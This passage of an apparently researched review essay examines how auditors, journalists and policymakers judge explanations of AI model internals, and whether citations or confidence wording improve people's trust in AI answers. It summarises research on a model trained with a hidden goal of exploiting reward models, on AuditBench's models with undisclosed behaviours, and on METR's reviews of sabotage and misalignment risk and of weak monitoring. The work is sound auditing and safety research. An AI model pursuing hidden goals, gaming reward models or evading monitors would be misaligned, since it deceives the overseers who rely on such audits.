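Lakkaraju and Bastani's experiment is good evidence about people who know a field but have to take an explanation of a model on trust, as many officials and hospital managers do. The experiment is weaker evidence about safety auditors, who can often run their own tests and whose job includes doubting the explanation.

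### Faults that nobody has described

Unlike the law students, an auditor often doesn't know which fault to look for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an engineer who receives a model that finds arthritis in knee X-rays. Nobody has told her that the model relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image, and the question is whether an explanation would alert her.

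The researchers trained some image classifiers to rely on an irrelevant cue and confirmed that adding the cue to other images changed the classifiers' answers. They then asked 200 people how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told only some participants about possible irrelevant cues.

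Some participants saw no explanation. Others saw heat maps, a list of the training images that had most influenced the classifier, or concept scores. The concept scores came from TCAV, a method that finds a direction in the classifier's internal activity for a concept the user names, such as "stripes", and measures how much that direction affects the prediction. The table gives the median rating in each condition.

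| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, with warning | Faulty model, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues emphasise that unwarned participants never conclusively rejected a faulty model, whichever explanation they saw. Even among warned participants, only those shown concept scores did so. This result matters most for an auditor who has to approve or reject a model, since a rating of 3 would not stop anyone from deploying it.

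But the median ratings are more encouraging than the paper's conclusion that the methods were ineffective without a warning. Unwarned people with no explanation rated the sound and faulty models the same, while those with heat maps or concept scores rated the faulty model one point lower than the sound one, so their trust matched the models' quality slightly better. The list of training images lowered the ratings of both models without creating a gap between them.

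The warning may also have helped less than it seems. Among people with concept scores, it lowered the median rating by one point for both the faulty model (from 3 to 2) and the sound model (from 4 to 3). People may therefore have become more suspicious without getting better at telling the models apart. But medians of whole-number ratings are crude and could hide a modest improvement.

Of these explanations, only concept scores involved reading a named concept from the model's internals, as many recent safety tools do. The main difficulty for auditors is that someone has to think of a concept before the method can test for it, so an auditor who never suspects the hospital tag will never see a score for it. In the researchers' separate tests, concept scores also failed to reveal reliance on a blurred background, even when the researchers tested for the blur. Heat maps often highlighted a tag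 that the model did not use, which could lead a suspicious auditor to reject a sound model.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the broader conclusion and proposes a different way to measure how much an explanation reveals about unknown cues. By this measure, explanations often contain much information about a model's reliance on irrelevant cues, though often in a form that people cannot see. The two papers are compatible if the difficulty is partly in reading the explanations. In that case, better training, or software that compares explanations, might help auditors find some of what they miss.

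Adebayo and colleagues' participants represent people who inspect a model with standard tools and limited time. Half of them had never trained a model, and the published averages combine everyone, so the experiment cannot show whether expertise helped. The planted cues were also simple, and a language model's hidden aim would be harder to anticipate than a tag on an X-ray.

### Teams searching for a planted goal

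The closest thing to a test of AI safety auditors used a language model with a flaw of that kind, the Claude variant with a hidden goal mentioned at the beginning. Marks and colleagues built it for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Developers often train a language model against a reward model, a second system that scores answers in place of a human judge. Marks and colleagues first trained their model on documents describing errors that reward models make, then trained it to exploit some of these errors. The resulting model tried to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, even when this made its answers worse.

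Four teams of researchers then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine its internals and training data found the hidden goal. The fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not. The successful teams' methods included searching for features with sparse autoencoders, trying to provoke revealing behaviour, and analysing the training data.

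The exercise shows that specialists can find a hidden goal they know nothing about in advance, which the participants in the dog-breed experiment had little chance of doing. It is much weaker evidence that the specialists succeeded because of internal tools. The teams that could look inside the model could also search its training data, where some documents described the errors the model had learned to exploit. The result could also be due to chance, since there were only four teams. If access had made no difference and one team was bound to fail, the restricted team would have been the one to fail a quarter of the time.

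The teams also knew they were taking part in an exercise, so they had reason to expect a flaw. Ordinary auditors don't know whether there is a flaw to find, and they must decide when to stop looking. The exercise tested whether specialists could detect a real problem, but because no team received a sound model, it did not measure how often they would have reported a hidden goal that did not exist.

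*AuditBench* (2026), a later study by Sheshadri and colleagues, separated the effects of different tools more cleanly, but it used an AI agent instead of human auditors. The researchers built 56 language models with hidden behaviours that the models did not disclose when asked, and gave the agent different sets of tools for investigating them. Tools that read the models' internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only sent the model messages and studied its replies. Some tools that produced useful evidence on their own did not improve the agent's conclusions, so better evidence doesn't guarantee a better audit.

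People might use the same evidence better or worse than an AI agent. No published study appears to have randomly assigned human safety auditors to work with or without tools for examining a model's internals. Other research on specialists relies on their own accounts. For example, Northeastern University's *Participant Information Sheet for Exempt Research* (2025) invites researchers to 15-to-30-minute interviews about their experiences with such tools. Interviews can show what specialists find useful or frustrating, but not whether the tools lead them to the right answer.

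### METR's reading of Anthropic's risk report

Professional reviewers sometimes publish their judgement of a company's safety argument. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has examined several of Anthropic's, beginning with the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). These reviews show what expert readers look for, but they are only indirect evidence about explanations of AI internals because they cover whole safety arguments.

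Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) runs to 186 pages. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The report's argument consists of graded claims. One is that severe, undiscovered misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is "very unlikely". Four supporting claims are that such misalignment is only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and they concern earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to cause trouble, the training of the current models, and tests of their alignment.

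The weaker claims support the stronger one only if they would not all fail for the same reason, just as with passing several checks. A layperson can follow every sentence of the argument and still be unable to judge whether this condition holds.

METR's researchers read the internal version of Anthropic's Risk Report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but their main reason was that the models' capabilities were limited, not that safeguards or training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

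How long the verdict holds depends on the reason for it. If a model is low-risk mainly because it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, a more capable successor may not be low-risk. The first limitation Anthropic lists is that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and an error there could also undermine METR's agreement. Short summaries easily omit the reason for the verdict. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers the review under the heading "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low", which is accurate but doesn't explain why METR thought so.

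The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Equally expert readers who saw only the public version would probably have rated the monitoring too highly. This is a single case, but it suggests that experts' judgement of a company's account depends heavily on what the company lets them see.

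Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight". They based it solely on Anthropic's internal report and did not collect their own evidence. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

METR's other reviews in 2026 also judged a conclusion separately from the argument for it. In March, METR (2026) found that a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developers generally represented the evidence clearly. In May, METR (2026) judged that another Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of AI automating AI research. METR criticised the report's survey for its sample size, lack of detail and framing of questions. In November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from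 automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

The reviewers could accept a conclusion and still find the case for it weak, and they asked how the evidence had been collected. Many participants in the lay experiments seemed to lack this skill. But specialists also disagree about what the evidence means. Anthropic gave the reviewers extensive access to unpublished information for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to interpret it.

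That assessment also shows how little of an expert's reasoning may reach the public. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions, but readers could not check most of the reasons for those conclusions.

If outsiders cannot check the reasons, the experts' independence matters more. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, is too small and has no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges compares this with accountancy, where such ties could disqualify an auditor. METR is willing to publish serious criticism, which suggests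 that it does not simply endorse what Anthropic writes, but these ties may still have subtler effects, such as giving a familiar colleague the benefit of the doubt.

Marks and colleagues could score their teams because their exercise had a known answer, though the flaw was artificial. METR judged real models, and nobody yet has a known answer to check its verdict against. People who accept METR's verdict have what Jacovi and colleagues call extrinsic trust, which is warranted only if the experts would have reached a different conclusion about a more dangerous model. In October, METR was not confident that the methods used would detect a higher level of risk.

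## What do the public and policymakers take from announcements about model internals?

METR's reviewers read Anthropic's internal report and could ask how the company had collected its evidence. Most other people learn about a finding from a headline or a short article. In October 2026, journalists covered a researcher's long essay about model internals within a day of publication, so their coverage can be compared with the original. The comparison doesn't show what readers came to believe, which no published study appears to have measured.

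### An essay about readable neurons

On October 15, Nick Cammarata published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, and previously worked at OpenAI. The essay argues against a belief he helped establish, that most individual neurons can't be interpreted because each one responds to several unrelated concepts. In the best-known example, a neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers explained such cases by superposition, the idea that a model with too few neurons for everything it learns uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. On that view, researchers have to separate these concepts, often with a sparse autoencoder, before they can study the model.

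Cammarata now thinks that he and others misread the evidence. Much of his case rests on InceptionV1, an image model from 2014 whose last layer once seemed to contain almost no interpretable neurons. He retrained it with more recent design improvements, without changing its size or training data, and found 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

Cammarata's evidence on language models is more tentative. He treats each neuron as having two "poles", one for positive values and one for negative. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model, he estimates that roughly 90% of these poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for much larger models but leaves the details to a later paper. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most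 generous measure. He credits better tools and newer models for the change, but some of it may come from differences in what each project counted as interpretable.

Cammarata calls the essay informal and a "working hypothesis", and a long footnote warns that the 90% figure depends on how much weight one gives to weak activity and on what counts as a single job. He had removed the figure, but early reviewers "felt unanchored" without it, so he restored it and asked readers to treat it as a rough guide. The title is unhedged, though, and so is the statement just below it that "we can now understand most neurons in models up to trillions of parameters". A journalist who relied on the top of the page would have overstated the case even if they reported it accurately.

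### From the essay to the headlines

The headline of *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), published in China the day after Cammarata's essay, begins "Overturning everything!" and ends with the claim that AI is not a black box and 99% of neurons are clearly visible. In the essay's opening summary, the closest match to the 99% figure is the result for the last layer of the retrained image model. A reader who saw only the headline would naturally apply the figure to chatbots, for which Cammarata's rough estimate was 90%.

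DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026) used the 90% figure and posed the larger claim, that AI was about to crack the AI black box, as a question. That is closer to the essay, but the headline still omitted that the audit was preliminary. It also changed "has one main job" to "can be explained", which is a stronger claim because a person can know that a neuron mostly responds to mentions of the Titanic without knowing what the model does with that information.

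In the United States, Futurism covered the essay in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think* (Landymore, 2026). The subheading quotes "industry figures" calling it a "major moment in scientific history", but the article attributes those words to one OpenAI researcher. Landymore explains that AI leaders were excited because understanding how models think may help people work out why AI agents go rogue, and stop them. He adds that this depends on Cammarata being right.

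That condition is too weak, because Cammarata could be right about neurons and the hope about rogue agents could still prove wrong. If most neurons have one nameable function, researchers have a good start on finding and naming patterns, but those are only the first steps toward a claim about safety.

Landymore mentions that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was among those who praised the essay. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, Altman took a particular interest in Cammarata's work while OpenAI was discussing a possible acquisition of Goodfire or a partnership with it. His praise may be sincere, but knowing about the talks would have given readers reason to weigh it differently.

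At least one outlet kept the doubts in its coverage. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) put the claim in quotation marks, attributed it to Cammarata, and placed an objection directly below the headline from Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who thought the claim stretched the word "readable" too far. Readers who stopped there would still have learned that specialists disagreed.

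A few headlines cannot show how common such distortion is, but research on health news suggests where it usually starts. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner et al., 2014) compared 462 press releases from British universities with the news stories that followed. When a release exaggerated what a study of animals meant for people, 86% of the stories did the same, compared with 10% when the release did not. The study is correlational, but it suggests that researchers and their press offices strongly influence what the public reads. Applying a result from an image model to "AI" in general is a similar leap. Cammarata's summary keeps the two kinds of model apart, so he isn't responsible for that leap, although he chose the title.

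### What other researchers replied

MIT Technology Review covered the dispute on October 19 under a headline about "the explosive claim that's upended the AI world". *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of that article, reports that it also included three critics. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch and thought it did not make the underlying problems any easier. Potts wrote *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* to answer people who think that interpretability is impossible in principle, so he is not opposed to the field. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture.

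Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, objected most directly to the effect on the public. He wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the most capable models, and that the essay gives people an unrealistic picture of the field. Anyone following the story could have seen three very different percentages within five days.

| Figure | Source | What it describes |
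|---|---|---|
| 99–100% | Cammarata | Easily interpretable neurons in the last layer of a retrained image model |
| About 90% | Cammarata | Neuron poles with one main job in a language model, from a preliminary audit |
| Less than 0.01% | Hilton | Share of the most capable models' inner workings that researchers understand |

The last two figures could both be roughly right, even though they look contradictory. Someone might learn the job titles of nine in ten people at a large company and still have almost no idea how the company reached a particular decision. Hilton's figure calls for as much caution as Cammarata's, because there is no agreed unit for measuring how much of a model someone understands.

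In the same article, Cammarata acknowledged that some people had taken his claims too far. He said the good news was not a full solution, and that how much combinations of neurons matter was still an open question. He also thought his message offered hope to AI safety researchers, who had little. The correction was clear, but it came four days after the essay, in an article with "explosive" in its headline.

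The later technical work is harder to turn into a headline. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues published Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, on November 10, 2026. Cammarata is one of its five authors. In one test of how many neurons a model needs at a time, they kept the most active neurons for each token (a word or word fragment), set the rest to zero, and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. The model is divided into sections called experts and uses only some of them for each token. Keeping 320 of the 4,096 neurons in those experts, about 8%, made the predictions only 2.9% worse on the standard measure of error.

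*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), by an outside group, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. From the smallest to the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The group also noted that Goodfire had left one section of its own model untouched and excluded it from the count. With that section included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons instead of 8%.

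Even if every label is right, 286,000 labels for a single token are far more than a person can follow, which matters for anyone hoping to read a whole model. The result doesn't refute Cammarata's 90%, which the group plans to test separately. The group measured how many neurons a model needs, not how many functions each one has, so its own title also goes further than its evidence.

Readers close to the field mostly kept the caveats. In *David Africa's Shortform*, Africa (2026) summarised the essay for other specialists and called its most optimistic version highly speculative. But his summary changed "not yet understood" to "looked like arbitrary mixtures", which makes a gap in knowledge sound like a finding. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praised Goodfire's work but pointed out that nobody outside the AI companies knows whether the methods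 apply to models whose designs are secret. Most chatbots the public uses run on such models.

### The comparison with an MRI scan

Whereas Cammarata's headlines concerned a result that researchers already had, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote about one he hoped for. His 2025 essay on interpretability described the long-term aim as something like a highly precise MRI scan for AI. Developers would scan a model for problems such as a tendency to deceive, change its training, and scan it again, as a doctor might scan a patient before and after treatment. He set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027.

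Examining a model's internals resembles a medical scan in some important ways. A doctor can use a scan to find an illness that the patient hasn't noticed or won't admit to, and internal evidence is valuable for the same reason, since it doesn't depend on the model's self-reports. Both take training to interpret. Researchers also change a model and examine it again, much as doctors compare scans from before and after treatment.

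Comparing interpretability tools to MRI scans overstates how much of a model the tools cover. An MRI scan of the head images all the tissue in the scanned area, though it may not show every disease there. Current tools for reading a model account for only part of its computation. A "clean scan" of a model sounds like a complete picture with nothing wrong in it, but it may mean that researchers looked for a few known patterns and didn't find them.

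The comparison also suggests more reliability than researchers can demonstrate. Radiologists can check a scan against surgery, a tissue sample or the patient's later health, and over many patients they learn how often scans miss a given disease. Researchers have no such record for hidden aims in AI models. Using internal activity to find out whether a model would deceive people may also be closer to using a brain scan to find out whether a patient is honest than to looking for a tumour, and hospitals don't use MRI to test honesty.

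Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott replied in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argue that a large model may be too complex for any explanation to be both accurate and short enough for a person to grasp. They want researchers to study larger patterns spread across a model instead of working upwards from neurons, much as weather forecasters study pressure systems rather than individual air molecules. Hendrycks helped develop such methods, so he too has a stake in the argument.

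Their objection is strong against a scan that reveals everything but weaker against a partial scan, which can find a real problem without explaining the rest of the model. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has since turned from full reverse-engineering to practical problems, and Lindsey's update describes a similar shift at Anthropic. Both shifts fit the more modest aim of a partial scan. But "MRI" suggests a finished, familiar technology, and a reader who remembers only that word will probably forget that Amodei was describing an ambition.

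### Metaphors in AI policy

A metaphor can matter more in a law than in a news story because it may suggest what kind of thing the law is dealing with. *AI is Like…* (Maas, 2023) collects 55 terms and analogies for AI, including "black box", "brain", "tool", "weapon" and "alien", along with some of their policy implications. Calling AI a weapon brings arms control to mind, while calling it a tool puts the focus on whoever uses it. Maas also reviews cases in which the choice of analogy affected how governments and courts dealt with the internet. These cases are evidence that metaphors can influence law, but it is hard to separate a metaphor's effect from the interests of the people who chose it when the evidence is historical.

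"Black box" is the term most relevant to model internals. It draws attention to what nobody can see, which supports rules requiring companies to explain or test their systems. A headline saying that AI is no longer a black box removes that support, even if the researcher didn't intend it to.

Cindy Grimm, a roboticist, raised a related concern in *The danger of anthropomorphic language in robotic AI systems* (2021), published by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. When engineers say that cameras "see" and software "recognises" things, people without technical training expect the system to do these things as a person would. If a city buys a system that "recognises pedestrians" under a contract that doesn't specify the lighting conditions or an acceptable failure rate, officials will struggle to show that the supplier broke its promise. A rule requiring developers to "understand"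 their models would have the same weakness. One company could meet it by naming 90% of the neurons in a model, while Hilton could reply that no company comes close to understanding its models.

Experiments on human-like descriptions of AI mostly found little effect on trust, but they did not test policy choices. The best-known experiments on metaphor and policy are about crime. In *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky had people read a short report on rising crime in an invented city. Everyone saw the same statistics, but some read that crime was a beast preying on the city and others that it was a virus infecting the city. When asked what the city should do, roughly three-quarters of the "beast" readers proposed tougher enforcement, compared with just over half of the "virus" readers. The others favoured social reforms. When asked what had influenced them,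 most people pointed to the statistics and very few named the metaphor.

The metaphor had an effect when it came early in the report, but not when Thibodeau and Boroditsky moved it to the end, which suggests that it affected how people interpreted the facts that followed. If that holds for AI, a metaphor in a headline can affect how people interpret the article, and a correction in the last paragraph is unlikely to undo that.

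However, the crime result has not always held up. Gerard Steen, Gudrun Reijnierse and Christian Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, ran four experiments with the same story and added a version without a metaphor. In two of the experiments, they also asked people for their preferences before they read the story. The metaphors made no difference. Reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, whichever version they read. The original experiments could not show this because they had no version without a metaphor.

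Thibodeau and Boroditsky answered with *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015), in which the metaphors again shifted people's choices. They argued that public opinion about crime had changed since the first experiments and that researchers had to allow for this when measuring the effect. This is reasonable, but an effect that appears only when measured under the right conditions is probably modest. There is enough evidence to take metaphors in policy seriously, but it is too mixed to assume that any particular one will change anyone's vote.

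In the crime experiments, "beast" and "virus" each suggest a remedy, either catching the beast or treating the virus at its source. "MRI" also suggests one, which is to scan every model and release those that pass. Someone who thinks in these terms might prefer compulsory scans to limits on what a model may do, even while the scans' miss rates are unknown. This prediction is a natural extension of the crime experiments, but nobody appears to have tested it.

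### What has reached legislators

Exaggerated claims about interpretability have reached legislators directly. In 2023, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz sent written evidence to a committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British parliament, for its inquiry into language models. The firm acknowledged that advocates of safety rules often call AI a black box, but claimed that recent advances had "resolved this issue". This was false, and that year Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret fewer than 2% of neurons. The firm invests in AI companies and had an interest in lighter regulation.

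The US government's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) is evidence to the contrary. It describes the inner workings of the most advanced systems as poorly understood and recommends funding interpretability research. Its drafters had not concluded from the announcements of the time that researchers could read models. But the plan predates Cammarata's essay by more than a year, and a single plan reveals little about what individual officials believe.

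The distortion appears in headlines and in evidence to a parliament. An effect on policymakers' confidence in AI is plausible but undocumented. No published experiment appears to have given legislators or officials an explanation of a model's internals and measured how safe they then thought the model was. Results from ordinary readers may not carry over to them. Legislators have staff and can call witnesses who disagree with one another, which should make a single headline matter less. But they also have to vote on many subjects they have had little time to study, so a familiar comparison such as an MRI scan may be the only part of a briefing they remember.

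## Which ways of presenting an explanation lead to better-judged trust?

Researchers can accompany an explanation with a link to a source, a statement of the model's confidence or known weaknesses, or a request to think before reading on. These additions work if people then accept more of a system's right outputs and fewer of its wrong ones. Some experiments measured both rates, while others measured only trust or overall accuracy. Almost all the experiments concern single outputs, such as an answer or a diagnosis, so they are indirect evidence about confidence in a model's safety.

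### Sources that readers can check

An explanation usually elaborates on an answer, whereas a source gives the reader something to check it against. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested both in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 US adults eight hard two-option questions with answers from Theta, a fictitious model that Chen and colleagues later used in their video experiment. Half of the answers were wrong. Answers came alone or with an explanation, three links to sources, or both.

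| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination (d′) | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | 51.5% |

The last two columns follow from the two acceptance rates. A negative d′ means people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. This happened because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly.

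Explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers and made people less curious. When Theta was wrong, 65% of people wanted to ask a follow-up question if they saw only the answer, compared with 28% if they also saw an explanation. Sources alone raised acceptance of right answers by 6 percentage points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10. These two effects differed by a statistically significant amount, but the researchers did not report the rise for right answers as significant on its own.

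Sources alone would not be the best choice for every model. Theta was right only half the time, and most people use much better models. If acceptance rates stayed the same for a model that was right 90% of the time, people would get about 69% of the questions right with sources alone and 74% with sources and an explanation. Adding the explanation would lead to more right answers for any model that is right more than about 57% of the time. This calculation is rough because people might accept more answers from a model they knew to be good.

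Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source link. When Theta was wrong, people reached the right answer 37% of the time if they clicked, 24% if they had links but did not click, and about 20% if they had no links. People chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful. People who clicked also took about twice as long, and they still got most of these questions wrong, even though the sources were real and generally accurate.

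Explanations do less harm when they reveal an error. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, one stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 70% of wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83% with consistent ones and about 73% with none. These figures combine answers shown with and without links. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight contradictions.

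### Citations as a sign of quality

A source might also raise trust simply by being present. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rated their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly assigned them to see no citations, one, or five. Some people saw irrelevant citations taken from other participants' questions.

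People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, and one citation raised trust about as much as five. They trusted answers with irrelevant citations less than answers with relevant ones. The paper's abstract states that even irrelevant citations raised trust, but the main text supports this less clearly. It compares answers that had irrelevant citations with answers that had none only for the answers that people checked, and finds no significant difference (7.55 against 7.73).

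People checked fewer than 10% of the answers that had citations, and "checking" meant only hovering over a citation to see the web address. They had less trust in the answers they checked than in the others. Checking may have lowered their trust, or they may have checked because they already had doubts. The researchers didn't score the answers for accuracy, so the experiment can't show whether the extra trust was deserved.

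The answers did not come from the cited sources, even when the citations were relevant. Ding and colleagues found those citations by searching the web for text that ChatGPT had already written, and Kim and colleagues took their links from a different AI service. A citation can therefore help people check an answer without showing how the model produced it. Many people may not realise this. In a preliminary study of 16 people by Kim and colleagues, nine thought ChatGPT's responses were at least somewhat faithful accounts of how it had reached its answers. Some thought so because the responses included sources or step-by-step working.

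### Evidence in the same window

More people might check the evidence if doing so took less effort. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people judged an AI's verdicts on eight claims, including one that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants could open two relevant documents without leaving the page, then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group saw no explanation, another saw reasons for the verdict, and a third saw reasons for the AI's level of certainty.

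| | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | Discrimination (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% | 0.98 |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 0.98 |
| Explanation of the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 1.03 |

The three groups were about equally good at telling right verdicts from wrong ones, and the small differences in how often they used the verdicts were not statistically significant. The researchers had expected the explanation of certainty to help most. Some participants understandably found it confusing, since one example listed the same piece of evidence as a reason both for and against the verdict.

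This time, almost two-thirds of people opened both evidence documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. In the group without explanations, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups. Explanations apparently replaced some of the reading without making decisions clearly better or worse. They may have saved effort, but in everyday use an explanation could misreport a document the user never opens.

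Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence helped people evaluate the AI. This is plausible, but every group had the evidence, so the experiment can't show how much it helped. The participants also knew their job was to assess the verdicts, and the instructions described the evidence as reasonably reliable. The setting can greatly affect how often people check. Kim and colleagues' participants clicked on sources 64% of the time when a researcher was watching, but 26% of the time in the online experiment.

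### Wording that matches the model's confidence

A language model gives each possible answer a probability, which is higher on average when the answer is right. Users rarely see this probability. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether wording could convey it. They had 301 people each read a model's answers to 40 questions and estimate how likely each answer was to be right.

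To measure discrimination, they took pairs of one right and one wrong answer and calculated how often the right one got the higher estimate. Guessing would give 50%. The models' own probabilities ranked the right answer higher in 75% to 78% of pairs. People who read the models' usual explanations did so in only 59% to 60%, so they were missing most of the information in the models' probabilities.

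In a second experiment, the researchers had the models state that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". They also varied the length of the explanations, from a bare statement of about nine words to a paragraph of around 60 to 115. People were more confident in an answer when the wording was surer and when the explanation was longer. But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with long explanations (54%) than with the bare statement (57%).

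One of the published examples suggests that the added reasons did not help because the model made them up to fit the wording it was told to use. GPT-3.5 had correctly answered that two carts move at the same velocity after they collide and stick together. When told to sound unsure, it wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together.

In this experiment, the wording did not depend on how confident the model was. To simulate wording that did, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In this subset, people's estimates were closer to the truth and better at separating right answers from wrong ones than in the first experiment. The result is promising, but nobody used a chatbot that adjusted its wording to its confidence. UC Irvine (2025), the researchers' university,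 blurs this point in a news release that describes the wording participants saw as "linked to the LLM's internal confidence".

Matched wording also did not improve people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions. People who learn that a model's answer is doubtful still don't know which of the other three options is right. Across the multiple-choice experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time, and when they chose a different one, they were right less often than the model would have been (33% against 39%). The wording would be more useful to people who could look up the answer, ask an expert, or put off the decision.

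It would also help only if the model's confidence were a good guide to accuracy. Warren and colleagues displayed the AI's certainty as a percentage, but chose the claims so that high-certainty verdicts were right no more often than low-certainty ones. People used 63% of the high-certainty verdicts and only 47% of the low-certainty ones. They had no way of knowing that the percentage was uninformative, and most chatbot users wouldn't either.

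### Telling people about a system's limits

A warning about a system's weaknesses might keep people from trusting it too much. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 418 people in the UK each rated their trust in 15 AI assessments of photographed skin lesions. For each lesion, they saw a melanoma score, a heat map and a reliability score. The reliability score measured how closely the model's internal activity for the photograph resembled its activity for similar training images.

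The researchers varied what people learned beforehand. One group saw no examples of the AI's output. Others saw two examples in which the AI was confident, two in which it was not, or one of each. A final group saw one of each and also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's result.

People who learned about this weakness trusted the individual assessments more than people who saw no examples, averaging 0.73 against 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1, but they had also received more information of other kinds. The fairest comparison is with the group that saw the same kinds of examples without the warning, and trust did not differ significantly between those two groups. It is also unclear whether the extra trust was better calibrated, because the result depended on which of six measures of the AI's performance the researchers compared it with. The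 experiment therefore gives little support to the idea that stating limits corrects excessive trust, at least when the warning is this general.

Ventura and colleagues also separated people's expectations from their experience by varying how often the AI was right in the cases people saw. On average, the set of cases accounted for about 31% of the variation in the gap between people's trust and the AI's actual performance, while the introduction accounted for about 3%. The researchers conclude that experience with the system matters more than what people learn beforehand.

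This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of experience. The set of cases determined what people saw and, for most measures, the performance with which the researchers compared their trust. Even if everyone had rated every case 0.70, the gap between trust and performance would have differed from set to set. The set accounted for only about 6% of the variation in the ratings themselves. Participants also did not learn the correct diagnoses as they went along, which may be why their trust became no better calibrated over the 15 cases.

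### When an output is not what people expected

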